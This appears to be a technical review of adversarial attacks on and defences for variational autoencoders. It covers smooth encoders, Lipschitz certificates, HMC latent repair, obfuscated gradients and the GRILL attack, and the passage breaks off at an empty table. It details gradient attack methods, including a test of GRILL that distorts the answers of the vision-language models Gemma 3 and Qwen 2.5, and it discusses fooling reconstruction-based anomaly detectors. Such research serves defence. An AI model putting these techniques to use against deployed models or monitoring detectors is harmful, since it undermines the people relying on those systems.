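Penalising total correlation in this model did not give the robustness they had seen with a single layer. They think this is probably because the output depends directly only on $z^1$, so an attacker who controls that layer can ignore the rest.

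Their alternative, the Seatbelt-VAE, replaces $p(x|z^1)$ with $p(x|z^1,\dots,z^L)$, so the decoder uses every layer. The training objective penalises total correlation in the top layer $z^L$. With one layer, the model is a β-TCVAE.

Because the attacker now has to deal with the codes at every layer, the latent attack minimised the sum of their distances to the target's codes. This worked slightly better than attacking only the top or bottom layer. The researchers also tried an output attack, and a latent attack that replaced the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For each dataset, they chose 10 pairs of original and target images and used 50 weights for the distortion penalty, making 500 attacks of each type on every model.

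Seatbelt-VAEs with four layers did best under all three attacks. On chairs and faces, the attacker's loss in the KL attack grew by a factor of about ten million at the largest values of $\beta$. That figure is hard to interpret because a KL divergence can become very large when the target's code has little noise. A more useful measure, the negative log-likelihood of the target image given the attacked code, roughly doubled. It depends on the squared distance between the target and the output.

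These measures can miss damage to the reconstruction. In one example, the attacker started with a photograph of the actor Hugh Jackman and tried to make the model output the magazine editor Anna Wintour. The ordinary VAE's output looked substantially like Wintour. The β-TCVAE's output looked like neither of them, while the Seatbelt-VAE's still looked like Jackman. The β-TCVAE's result would count as a successful defence if measured by distance from the target, although the attack had ruined the reconstruction.

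Willetts and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latent codes and attacked the VAE by choosing a target image with a different label. This table gives the classifiers' accuracy on SVHN house numbers and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Model | SVHN, no attack | SVHN, attacked | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 72% | 15% | 57% | 16% |
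| β-TCVAE | 69% | 46% | 49% | 26% |
| Seatbelt-VAE | 78% | 57% | 48% | 39% |

On CIFAR-10, the gain under attack came with a loss of 9 percentage points on unaltered images. The test also used only one weight for the distortion penalty. Matching several layers of codes is a hard optimisation problem, as it was with DRAW, so some of the Seatbelt-VAE's apparent strength may reflect a weak attack. Stronger attacks on regularised VAEs later showed that this concern was justified.

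### Encoding the model's own outputs

Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, attributed the problem to the VAE objective, which constrains the encoder on the training images but not on the other inputs an attacker can use. They used adversarial training to make the encoder smoother. An attack produces an altered copy of each training image, and an extra term in the objective encourages the encoder to give both versions similar codes.

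Running an attack throughout training takes a lot of computation. In *The Autoencoding Variational Autoencoder* (2020), the same researchers and Sven Gowal used images from the VAE's own decoder instead. They had noticed that an ordinary VAE's encoder often fails to map a decoded image back to roughly the code that produced it. When they repeatedly encoded and decoded a coloured MNIST digit, the image drifted from the original.

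Their model, the AVAE, adds a second pass to training. The encoder produces a code $z$ for a training image, the decoder turns $z$ into a new image, and the encoder produces a code $z'$ for that image. The objective then includes

$$\log p_\rho(z'|z) = -\frac{\|z'-\rho z\|_2^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}+\text{constant},$$

which is highest when $z'$ is close to $z$ (for $\rho$ near 1). With the value they used in their main comparison, $\rho=0.975$, this term treats differences of about 0.22 per entry as normal. Another term discourages the encoder from removing its noise. Only the encoder learns from these additions, because the researchers hold the decoder fixed when they compute the gradients.

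Cemgil and colleagues then froze each encoder, trained a linear classifier on its codes, and attacked the two together using PGD with a max-norm limit on the perturbation. These are the accuracies for recognising coloured MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Training time is relative to the ordinary VAE.

| Model | No attack | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.2 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
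| Ordinary VAE | 93.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Smooth encoder, trained with budget 0.1 | 94.3% | 89.6% | 1.8% | 4 |
| Smooth encoder, trained with budget 0.2 | 95.7% | 92.6% | 87.3% | 4 |
| AVAE | 97.3% | 88.1% | 54.8% | 1.5 |
| VAE with AVAE training added afterwards | 94.1% | 72.8% | 20.8% | 1.5 |

The smooth encoder is the better choice if the defender knows the attacker's budget and has enough time to train it. But its protection almost disappears against attacks that exceed the budget used in training, while the AVAE's accuracy falls more gradually. The last row shows that someone with a trained VAE can make it more robust using only images from its decoder, without the original training data.

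The results on CelebA varied widely by task. Under a budget of 0.1, a classifier that used the AVAE's codes to detect moustaches kept an accuracy of 91.5%, but one that detected smiles fell from 77.7% to 3.6%. Few people in CelebA have moustaches, so a classifier can score well by nearly always answering no, and an attacker may find it hard to change that answer. About half of the faces are smiling, so the low score on that task suggests that the codes were much less robust than the best results imply.

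The AVAE also generated somewhat worse images. On coloured MNIST, its Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of generated and real images differ, was 15.46, compared with 12.44 for the ordinary VAE.

### Defining robustness for a continuous, random output

All these defences passed tests against particular attacks, but a better attack might still defeat them. For a classifier, researchers can sometimes prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the label. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020) explained why this definition of robustness doesn't work for VAEs. Almost any change to a VAE's input changes its output a little, so the radius within which the output stays constant would be zero. The output also varies for a fixed input, because the code is random.

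They therefore asked whether the output will probably stay close to where it was. In the notation of later work, a model $f$ is $(r,\varepsilon)$-robust to a perturbation $\delta$ of the input $x$ if

$$\Pr\big[\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le r\big]>\varepsilon .$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not a perturbation budget, and $r$ is the largest change in the output that the defender will tolerate. Camuto and colleagues mostly used $\varepsilon=0.5$, which requires an acceptable output to be more likely than an unacceptable one. The robustness margin $R$ is the largest radius for which the model is $(r,\varepsilon)$-robust to every perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below $R$.

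This definition needs no target image. To test it, the researchers introduced the maximum damage attack, which looks for the perturbation within a fixed $L_2$ budget that moves the reconstruction farthest from the original one. The blurred Jackman would be a success for this attack, but not for a targeted one.

They also derived an approximate lower bound on the margin for $\varepsilon=0.5$:

$$R\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\min_j\sigma_j\;\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\|J\|_F}.$$

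Here $p$ is the probability that the reconstruction stays within $r$ without an attack. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts this probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, so $p=0.84$ gives about 1 and $p=0.5$ gives 0. $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's mean with respect to the input, and $\|J\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

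The proof considers the worst possible decoder, for which a flat boundary in latent space separates codes with acceptable outputs from codes with unacceptable ones. If the code falls on the acceptable side with probability $p$, its mean lies $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the boundary. The attacker has to move the mean to the boundary to reduce this probability to one half. The distance is shortest in the direction where the code has the least noise, and $\|J\|_F$ limits how far a given change to the input can move the code.

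More encoder noise therefore helps up to a point, but too much spoils the reconstructions even without an attack, which lowers $p$ and eventually removes the margin. When Camuto and colleagues added constants of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 to the encoder's standard deviation on MNIST, the estimated margin grew each time. Raising $\beta$ in a β-VAE increased the noise and reduced the derivatives, which helps explain why Willetts and colleagues had found that penalties of this kind made attacks harder.

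The bound is not a full guarantee, because it treats the encoder as linear near the input and assumes the perturbation affects only the mean of the code. It also depends on quantities that researchers can measure only after training. Penalising the derivatives directly during training made the models worse at generating images.

### Lipschitz-VAEs and their certificate

In *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, Barrett, Camuto and colleagues limited the networks' Lipschitz constants so that a designer could choose a guarantee before training. Let $a$ be the limit for the decoder and $b$ the limit for the encoder's mean, and let the encoder's standard deviations $\sigma$ be the same for every input.

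The proof works backwards from the output. If $z$ is a code for the original input and $z_\delta$ a code for the perturbed one, then

$$\|D(z_\delta)-D(z)\|_2\le a\,\|z_\delta-z\|_2 .$$

The output therefore changes by at most $r$ whenever the codes are within $r/a$ of each other. The perturbation moves the mean of the code by at most $b\|\delta\|_2$, and the noise moves both codes at random, so the expected squared distance between the codes is at most $b^2\|\delta\|_2^2+4\|\sigma\|_2^2$.

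Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. It states that a non-negative quantity reaches a level $t$ with probability at most its average divided by $t$. Applying it to the squared distance gives

$$\Pr\big[\|D(z_\delta)-D(z)\|_2\ge r\big]\;\le\;\frac{a^2\big(b^2\|\delta\|_2^2+4\|\sigma\|_2^2\big)}{r^2}.$$

For $(r,\varepsilon)$-robustness, this failure probability has to stay below $1-\varepsilon$. Solving for the size of the perturbation gives a radius that holds for every input:

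$$R\;\ge\;\frac{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)(r/a)^2-4\|\sigma\|_2^2}}{b}.$$

If the quantity under the root is negative, the formula gives no guarantee.

For $r=8$, $\varepsilon=0.5$, $\|\sigma\|_2=0.1$ and $a=b=5$, the radius is $\sqrt{0.5\,(8/5)^2-0.04}\,/\,5$, or about 0.22. With $a=b=10$, it is about 0.05. Doubling both constants cuts the radius to roughly a quarter, because the encoder and the decoder each stretch the perturbation.

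Barrett and colleagues derived a second bound from the chi-squared distribution, which describes sums of squared Gaussian variables. The model's guaranteed radius is the larger of the two bounds. For codes with 10 entries and the same values of $r$ and $\|\sigma\|_2$, the formulas give these results.

| Lipschitz constants | Required probability $\varepsilon$ | Markov bound | Chi-squared bound |
|---|---|---|---|
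| $a=b=5$ | 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| $a=b=5$ | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| $a=b=10$ | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| $a=b=10$ | 0.95 | none | none |

The guarantees are modest, because they cover only small perturbations and allow large changes in the output. On an MNIST image of 784 pixels, a perturbation with norm 0.22 amounts to about two grey levels out of 255 if the attacker spreads it evenly, and one with norm 0.05 to about half a level. A typical MNIST digit has an $L_2$ norm of about 9, so $r=8$ allows the output to change by nearly as much as erasing the digit would change it. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the change only has to stay within that limit more than half the time.

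Barrett and colleagues enforced the constants by limiting each layer separately. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network with $L$ layers stays within a limit of $M$ if each layer's constant is at most $M^{1/L}$. Their networks had three layers, so each layer's limit was about 1.71 for $M=5$ and 2.15 for $M=10$.

A matrix stretches distances by at most its largest singular value, and the singular values of an orthonormal matrix are all 1. Before each layer's matrix $W$ multiplies its input, an algorithm called Björck orthonormalisation replaces it with a nearly orthonormal one by repeating the step

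$$W\leftarrow W\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W^{\mathsf T}W)\big).$$

Each step changes a singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The layer then multiplies its result by $M^{1/L}$. The whole procedure is differentiable, so training works as usual. The researchers used 3 steps at first and 50 to fine-tune the finished model.

They also replaced the ReLU, a common activation function that sets negative values to zero, with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups. The ReLU does not stretch distances, but it shrinks gradients, which restricts the functions a network can learn under a Lipschitz limit. GroupSort preserves the size of the gradient.

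The experiments used fully connected networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images. To estimate the true margin, Barrett and colleagues ran maximum damage attacks from several random starting points and reduced the allowed perturbation until every attack failed. This estimate may be too high, but it should never fall below the certificate, which is a lower bound on the true margin. The estimate was above the certificate in every case, often far above it. They accepted this looseness as probably unavoidable for a guarantee that has to cover every input in advance.

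Lipschitz-VAEs had larger estimated margins on average than ordinary VAEs, and the margins grew as the Lipschitz constants became smaller. The useful constants were between about 5 and 10. Smaller constants degraded the reconstructions too much, and larger ones left the models about as robust as ordinary VAEs. More robust models within this range gave the original images a lower likelihood, so the designer still has to trade reconstruction quality for robustness.

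Limiting the Lipschitz constants made the Lipschitz-VAEs spread their codes far beyond the prior. This happens because a decoder with a constant of 5 can output two images that are 10 apart only if their codes are at least 2 apart. The spreading makes codes drawn from the prior less useful for generating images and could again leave gaps between codes, as in a lookup table. Giving the KL term more weight, as in a β-VAE, reduced the spreading.

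*Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) introduces CIVET, a method that calculates a limit on the VAE's worst error over a region of possible inputs and trains the network to lower that limit. CIVET requires neither Lipschitz constraints nor a fixed encoder variance, and the paper presents it as the first certified training method for VAEs to avoid both. One motivation is the use of VAEs in wireless networks, where errors could affect safety. Other researchers have worked on repairing the codes of attacked images after training, or on robust encoders for diffusion models.

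### Attacking the code directly

A smoother encoder offers no protection if the attacker can skip it. Lu and Chen (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Generative Autoencoders in the Latent Space*, considered a system that sends latent codes over a communication channel. The attacker interferes with the channel and changes the code $z_0$ to

$$z^*=\arg\max_{\|z-z_0\|_2\le\eta} d\big(D(z),D(z_0)\big),$$

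where $\eta$ limits the change to the code and $d$ measures the difference between the reconstructions. In a targeted version, the attacker instead brings the output close to a chosen image.

Lu and Chen ran 10 steps of PGD against models trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA. The reconstructions steadily worsened as $\eta$ grew. On MNIST, an attack meant to produce an all-black image nearly did so at $\eta=1$.

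The researchers followed Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues in scoring the models by an area under or above a distortion curve. Deterministic autoencoders did better than VAEs with the same architecture and regularisation, but the advantage was small and shrank as the codes grew longer. In one comparison, the scores were 0.0490 and 0.0431 on MNIST, with 10-entry codes, and 0.0376 and 0.0375 on CelebA, with 128-entry codes. Saseendran, Skubch and colleagues had already proposed a deterministic autoencoder in 2022 as a more robust alternative to VAEs.

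More surprisingly, raising the β-TCVAE's penalty on total correlation from 1 to 50 lowered its resistance to attacks on the code by 4% to 19%, depending on which of four measures of image quality the researchers used. Willetts and colleagues had found that the same penalty made attacks on the input harder. The two results are compatible because only attacks on the input pass through the encoder. The comparison also depends on scale, because a step of a given length does more damage in a model that packs its codes closely together. A Lipschitz limit on the decoder would help against both kinds of attack, since with a Lipschitz constant of $a$, a change of size $\eta$ in the code can move the output by at most $a\eta$.

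Lu and Chen tried adversarial training on the decoder. After each ordinary update, PGD generated altered codes within a limit of $\eta=0.05$, and the decoder learned to reconstruct the original images from them. The resulting model was more robust than the ordinary VAE at every attack strength they tested, according to one measure of image similarity. According to another, it was more robust against weak attacks but less robust against strong ones.

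## How weak attacks overstated the robustness of autoencoders

Smoother encoders and Lipschitz limits both require training the VAE differently. In *Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022), Kuzina, Welling and Tomczak left the trained model unchanged and repaired each latent code when the model was in use. The repair worked well against standard attacks, but other researchers then found that these attacks often stop early because some layers shrink the gradient the attacker follows. Stronger attacks did more damage to autoencoders, both with and without repaired codes.

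### Repairing a latent code

A latent attack fools the encoder. Suppose it gives a slightly altered 7 the code of a 0. The input still looks like a 7, so a code that decodes into a 0 explains it badly. The defender can detect this without seeing the original image, because the decoder assigns a probability $p(x_a|z)$ to the altered image $x_a = x+\delta$ for any code $z$. By Bayes' rule, the model's true distribution of codes for that image is

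$$p(z|x_a)\;\propto\;p(x_a|z)\,p(z).$$

Kuzina and colleagues hypothesised that attacks push codes into regions where this probability is low, and that moving a code back to a likely region would undo much of the damage.

To move the codes they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), an algorithm that draws samples from a distribution known only up to a constant factor. HMC treats the code as the position of a particle on a surface with height

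$$U(z) = -\log p(x_a|z) - \log p(z).$$

Codes on low ground explain the input well and are also likely under the prior. The repair starts from the code that the encoder produced and repeats three steps:

1. Give the particle a random momentum $v$, drawn from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate its motion over the surface in a few small steps, using the gradient of $U$ to update the momentum.
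3. Compare the total energy $H = U(z)+\tfrac12\|v\|^2$ before and after, and accept the new position with probability $\min(1, e^{H_{\text{before}}-H_{\text{after}}})$. Otherwise, return to the old position.

On MNIST, the researchers ran 500 rounds of 20 small steps each. They could have searched for the single most probable code instead, but that code may not resemble a typical random sample from the encoder's distribution, which is what the decoder trained on.

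They also proved a bound on how far the repaired codes can be from the ones the encoder would have given the original image. It uses the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If $q_T$ is the distribution of codes after $T$ rounds of HMC, then

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(q_T(z|x_a),\,q(z|x)\big)\le \mathrm{TV}\big(q_T(z|x_a),\,p(z|x_a)\big)+\sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big)}+o\big(\sqrt{\|\delta\|}\big).$$

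The first term on the right approaches zero as HMC runs for longer. The second is the encoder's ordinary approximation error, which is present even without an attack. The third comes from the difference between the true distributions for the original and altered images, and it shrinks faster than the square root of the perturbation's size. This explains why the repair can work, but it is not a certificate like the one for Lipschitz-VAEs, because the third term is characterized only as the perturbation becomes vanishingly small and has no numerical value for a given perturbation size.

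### What the repair achieved

Kuzina and colleagues attacked the encoder with 50 steps of PGD under a max-norm limit, making 10 attempts on each of 50 images. They compared the reconstructions of the original and attacked images using a similarity score that equals 1 when two images are identical. In a separate test, they trained a linear classifier on the latent codes and attacked its labels.

| Dataset | Repair | Similarity, budget 0.1 | Similarity, budget 0.2 | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, budget 0.1 | Accuracy, budget 0.2 |
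|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.70 | 0.36 | 90% | 8% | 5% |
| MNIST | HMC | 0.88 | 0.76 | 76% | 25% | 19% |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 0.59 | 0.47 | 78% | 0% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 0.66 | 0.54 | 56% | 14% | 13% |
| Coloured MNIST (digit) | None | 0.36 | 0.19 | 100% | 4% | 2% |
| Coloured MNIST (digit) | HMC | 0.96 | 0.90 | 42% | 16% | 11% |

The repair improved the reconstructions on all three datasets, and on coloured MNIST it almost reversed the attack. It also helped NVAE, a VAE with many layers of codes, on MNIST and CelebA. Classification improved much less. On unaltered inputs, the repair improved reconstruction (the squared error on MNIST fell from 579 to 478) but reduced classification accuracy on coloured digits from 100% to 42%, although Kuzina and colleagues wrote that it does not reduce performance on such inputs. The classifier had learned from the encoder's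 unrepaired codes, so the repaired ones may have been unfamiliar to it.

HMC had mixed results against the training methods. It beat both the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE, neither of which was consistently more robust than an ordinary VAE in these tests. But Cemgil and colleagues had reported 88% accuracy for the AVAE on coloured digits at a budget of 0.1, compared with 16% for HMC. Kuzina and colleagues suspected a mistake in the earlier work, because its figures for reconstruction error and image quality were much worse than their own.

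HMC is also slow. On MNIST, 500 rounds increased the time per image from 0.0001 to 0.05 seconds. For NVAE on CelebA, the 1,000 rounds used in the experiments increased it from 0.4 to 63 seconds.

In these tests, the attacker was assumed not to know about the repair and perhaps to have no access to the decoder. In a smaller test, Kuzina and colleagues let the attacker run HMC too and maximise the distance between the resulting codes. With small budgets this attack failed, leaving the two reconstructions about as similar as the two inputs. With very large budgets it succeeded, but only by visibly changing the digit, for example from a 4 to a 0. Kuzina and colleagues suggested that randomness made the attack harder, because HMC can take a different path after every update. Research on classifiers gives a reason to be cautious about such results, and the researchers named stronger adaptive attacks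 as future work.

### Defences that only hide the gradient

A gradient-based attack can fail because no damaging perturbation exists within the budget, or because the gradient doesn't lead to one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where a defence's design makes its gradient useless to the attacker. They examined nine classifier defences recently presented at a major machine learning conference. Of the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, they broke six completely and one partially.

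Some defences included a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values. Athalye and colleagues ran this step normally when computing the output but replaced it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Other defences were random, so the gradient from a single run was unreliable. One of these switched off neurons at random, and averaging the gradients of 10 runs at every step of the attack reduced its accuracy to zero. A third group of defences ran a long loop of computations, through which gradients can shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

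PixelDefend, one of the defences with a long loop, is much like the HMC repair. Before classifying an image, it uses a generative model to find a more probable image nearby. Its designers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and considered an attack on the whole system impractical because the gradients vanish and take a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 9% by using a smooth approximation of the loop. The HMC repair combines the two difficulties, randomness and a long loop.

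Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an evaluation may suffer from this problem:

- A single-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- The attack sometimes fails even with an unlimited budget.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

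DRAW appeared nearly invulnerable to latent attacks, which fits the third sign, since the attack fell short even when distortion was not penalised. However, some defences with obfuscated gradients do not show these signs, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

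Defences can fail even when their designers have tested them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen such published defences. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each needs careful tuning to the defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) now lets researchers test that conclusion by measuring whether language models can break published image defences without human help.

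The problem has kept returning, for example with diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model, in the hope of removing any adversarial perturbation as well. Early evaluations often approximated the gradient, because computing it exactly through the whole process takes a lot of memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) showed that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, was less effective against such purifiers than PGD with gradients averaged over the model's randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients, also averaged, and found that two well-known purifiers were less robust than their designers had claimed. *TARO* (2026) reports 0% accuracy for two standard purifiers under a newer adaptive attack, although that attack makes smooth changes across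 the image and is not subject to the usual limit on each pixel.

*Keep It Real* (2025) tested neural image compressors as a way to clean images before classification. One compressor resisted attacks that used its own gradient but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used a substitute gradient. A more realistic compressor remained fairly robust under the same tests, so stronger attacks do not always break a defence. According to *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), privacy defences against the reconstruction of training data also looked stronger than they were because researchers had tested them only with fixed attacks.

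### Layers that shrink the attacker's gradient

An undefended autoencoder can have the same problem by accident. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues, at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, traced the weakness of existing attacks to layers with singular values close to zero. A layer with weight matrix $W$ multiplies its input by $W$. To compute the gradient for an attack, backpropagation multiplies by the transpose $W^{\mathsf T}$, which has the same singular values. If one of them is 0.001, the part of the gradient along the corresponding direction shrinks by a factor of 1,000. Two such layers in a row can shrink it by a factor of a million.

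The condition number compares a matrix's largest singular value with its smallest non-zero one:

$$\kappa(W)=\frac{\sigma_{\max}(W)}{\sigma_{\min}(W)}.$$

If $W$ sends some direction to exactly zero, $\kappa$ is infinite by definition. A matrix with singular values 10 and 0.001 has a condition number of 10,000, and matrices with large condition numbers are called ill-conditioned. An encoder that compresses its input is always ill-conditioned, because it has to discard some directions. Training can add more near-zero singular values in individual layers. Most work on robustness limits only the largest singular value. The method used for Lipschitz-VAEs pushes all of a layer's singular values towards the same size, so it should cause less ill-conditioning.

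A change in a direction with a tiny gradient can still have a large effect, because the gradient describes only the effect of extremely small changes. If networks were linear, a layer that shrinks the gradient would shrink a perturbation by the same factor, but neural networks are not linear. Consider a unit that outputs $\mathrm{sigmoid}(20(u-0.5))$, where $u$ is the activation of an earlier layer. At $u=0$ the slope is about 0.0009, and raising $u$ by 0.01 changes the output by only about 0.00001, but raising $u$ to 1 takes the output from almost 0 to almost 1. An attacker who follows the gradient of the output has little reason to raise $u$, while one who tries to change $u$ as much as possible will cross the threshold at 0.5. Larger steps alone don't solve the problem when there are many directions, because they magnify the strong parts of the gradient along with the weak ones.

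*Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* (Gupta and Ajanthan, 2020) had reported similarly overstated robustness in classifiers with low-precision weights. These models appeared robust because the attacker's gradient vanished. When the researchers rescaled the outputs without changing the decision boundary, the attacks succeeded almost every time. This remedy depends on the classifier's final softmax, so it does not carry over to autoencoders.

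### Multiplying the distortions

The method of Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues is called GRILL, short for Gradient Signal Restoration in Ill-Conditioned Layers. A simpler version uses only the latent code and the output. Let $A$ be the distance between the codes of the original and altered images, and $B$ the distance between their reconstructions. A latent attack maximises $A$ and an output attack maximises $B$, while this attack maximises the product $AB$. By the product rule, its gradient is

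$$\nabla(AB)=A\,\nabla B+B\,\nabla A .$$

In one dimension, suppose that the output distortion $B$ is 2 but its gradient is only 0.001, because the decoder is ill-conditioned. The latent distortion $A$ is 3, with a gradient of 0.5. The gradient of the product is then

$$3\times0.001+2\times0.5=1.003 .$$

An output attack would have had only the gradient of 0.001 to use. Almost all of the new gradient comes from the latent code, so the attack can keep adjusting the input even when the decoder contributes little gradient.

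The restored part is multiplied by $B$, so it is also small at the start of an attack, when the output has hardly changed. This probably matters little, since the researchers used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its step size to recent gradients. Multiplying the distances also avoids having to choose a weight for each. A 1% increase in either raises the product by 1%, whereas in a sum the distance with larger values would tend to dominate.

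The latent code does not help if the near-zero singular values are inside the encoder. GRILL therefore treats every point between two layers as a possible latent code. For a network with $n$ layers, it maximises

$$B\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\Delta_k ,$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the distance between the activations of the original and altered images after layer $k$. Layers before an ill-conditioned one still supply a useful gradient. *DiffAttack* (2023) had used a related idea against diffusion purifiers, adding a loss on the purifier's reconstructions to the usual classification loss. GRILL needs no label or classifier.

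### Results on five autoencoders

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL on five models. They used CelebA faces for the β-VAE, the β-TCVAE and NVAE, and a different face dataset for DiffAE, whose decoder is a diffusion model. For the masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image, they used ImageNet photographs. In the main tests, they added the same pattern to every image, known as a universal perturbation, and evaluated each combination of attack and distance measure on 2,000 images.

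This table gives the increase in output distortion over the best older attack the researchers ran. The last column is for models protected by the HMC repair.

| Model | Ill-conditioning | Increase, no defence | Increase, HMC repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Severe, in many layers | 38% to 57% | up to 102% |
| DiffAE | Severe, in the last encoder layer | 14% to 16% | up to 15% |
| β-TCVAE | Mild | up to 13% | up to 35% |
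| β-VAE | Mild | about equal | up to 78% |
| Masked autoencoder | Mild | about equal | none |

Without a defence, GRILL's largest gain was on NVAE, the model with the most ill-conditioned layers, as the explanation predicts. The older attack caused only about 64% to 72% as much damage to NVAE as GRILL did. The β-TCVAE fits the explanation less well, because GRILL helped even though that model's layers were only mildly ill-conditioned. The researchers took this to suggest that GRILL does more than restore gradients. They estimated condition numbers from the layers' weights, which do not fully determine how gradients behave at a particular image.

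The gradients provided more direct evidence. During the older attacks on NVAE and DiffAE, the gradients stayed tightly clustered around zero, while GRILL's were larger and more spread out. The older attacks also levelled off sooner. On NVAE, GRILL became steadily stronger as the researchers increased the share of layers in the sum from 30% to 100%. The attack became much weaker when they added up the layers' distortions without the factor $B$, so the extra layers alone do not explain the improvement.

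Decoding takes a lot of computation in NVAE and DiffAE, so the researchers ran both GRILL and the older latent attack on the encoder alone and did not try an output attack. Output attacks had done far more damage than latent attacks to the 16-step DRAW models, and the same could be true of NVAE and DiffAE. In tests with a separate perturbation for each image, the latent attack often left the reconstructions of both models almost intact, while GRILL distorted faces severely with changes that were hard to see. GRILL's advantage does not come from extra computation, because each step of the two attacks takes about the same amount.

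### A stronger test of the HMC repair

For the last column of the table, the attacker knew about the repair and maximised the distortion that remained after it. On the β-VAE, GRILL was up to 78% better than the best older attack when the repair was used, but no better without it. The repair acts on the latent code, and according to Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues it suppresses the older attacks more than GRILL, which can still use gradients from earlier layers. GRILL gained nothing on the masked autoencoder, where the repair was less effective because that model's codes are not random.

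These percentages compare two attacks on the same defended model, so they don't measure how much the repair helps. Suppose both attacks cause a distortion of 100 on an undefended model, and the repair reduces the older attack's distortion to 40. An attack that is 78% stronger would then cause a distortion of about 71. Measured with the older attack, the repair would appear to remove 60% of the damage, but it would remove only 29% against the stronger one. These numbers are invented, but in the real tests the repair did lower overall distortion, even against GRILL, though earlier evaluations had overstated its benefit.

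The results are also consistent with the original experiments under those experiments' assumptions. Kuzina and colleagues measured similarity for individual images and mainly considered an attacker who was unaware of the repair. Assuming such an attacker is reasonable if the defender can keep the decoder secret, but not in the scenario Kos and colleagues described, where the attacker has a copy of the model.

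### Vision-language models and the limits of GRILL

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues also tried GRILL on two vision-language models, Gemma 3 (4.3 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (8.3 billion), which answer questions about images. Both models contain many layers with near-zero singular values. They treated the scores for possible output words as the output and the hidden layers as the latent codes. On 300 images, GRILL changed the meaning of Gemma 3's answers more than five other attacks did. For Qwen 2.5, they reported only examples because a full evaluation would have required too many resources.

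GRILL's advantage was clearest for very small perturbations, and the other attacks matched it with larger ones. In one example, GRILL made Gemma 3 respond to a photograph of a Bolivian salt flat with little more than "100%" repeated. An ordinary output attack with the same budget made the model describe Inca terraces in Peru, which is just as wrong. These results are preliminary and both models are now old, so they are weak evidence of how current systems would behave.

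GRILL needs the model's weights and the activations of its layers, so it cannot measure what a black-box attacker could do. It also requires continuous codes, so it does not directly apply to autoencoders such as the VQ-VAE, which choose each part of the code from a fixed list. Standard HMC cannot repair such codes, although Kuzina and colleagues suggested other sampling methods that might.

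## Anomaly detectors that judge inputs by reconstruction error

Most of the attacks described so far are meant to spoil a reconstruction. When an autoencoder serves as an anomaly detector, the attacker may instead want the network to reproduce an abnormal input almost perfectly. People use such detectors to monitor machinery, computer networks, medical scans and surveillance video, so a missed anomaly can cause harm.

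The method needs only normal training data, which suits these uses because faults and attacks are rare. After training, the detector computes the reconstruction error of each new input and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$:

$$\|x-D(E(x))\|_2^2>\theta .$$

The defender can set $\theta$ at a high percentile of the errors on the training data. With the 99.5th percentile, one training input in 200 lies above the threshold. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms. (Other detectors use a likelihood as the score, and reconstruction error can also help to reveal attacks on a classifier.)

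The method relies on the assumption that the network will reconstruct anomalies badly because it has never trained on them. But training lowers the error on normal inputs without doing anything to keep it high on other inputs.

### Perfect reconstruction far from the training data

A small linear example shows how the assumption fails. Suppose each input consists of readings from two sensors that normally agree, so the training data lie close to the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The code is the mean of the two readings, $m=(x_1+x_2)/2$, and the decoder repeats it to give $(m,m)$. The squared error is $(x_1-x_2)^2/2$.

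| Input | Reconstruction | Squared error | Distance from the segment |
|---|---|---|---|
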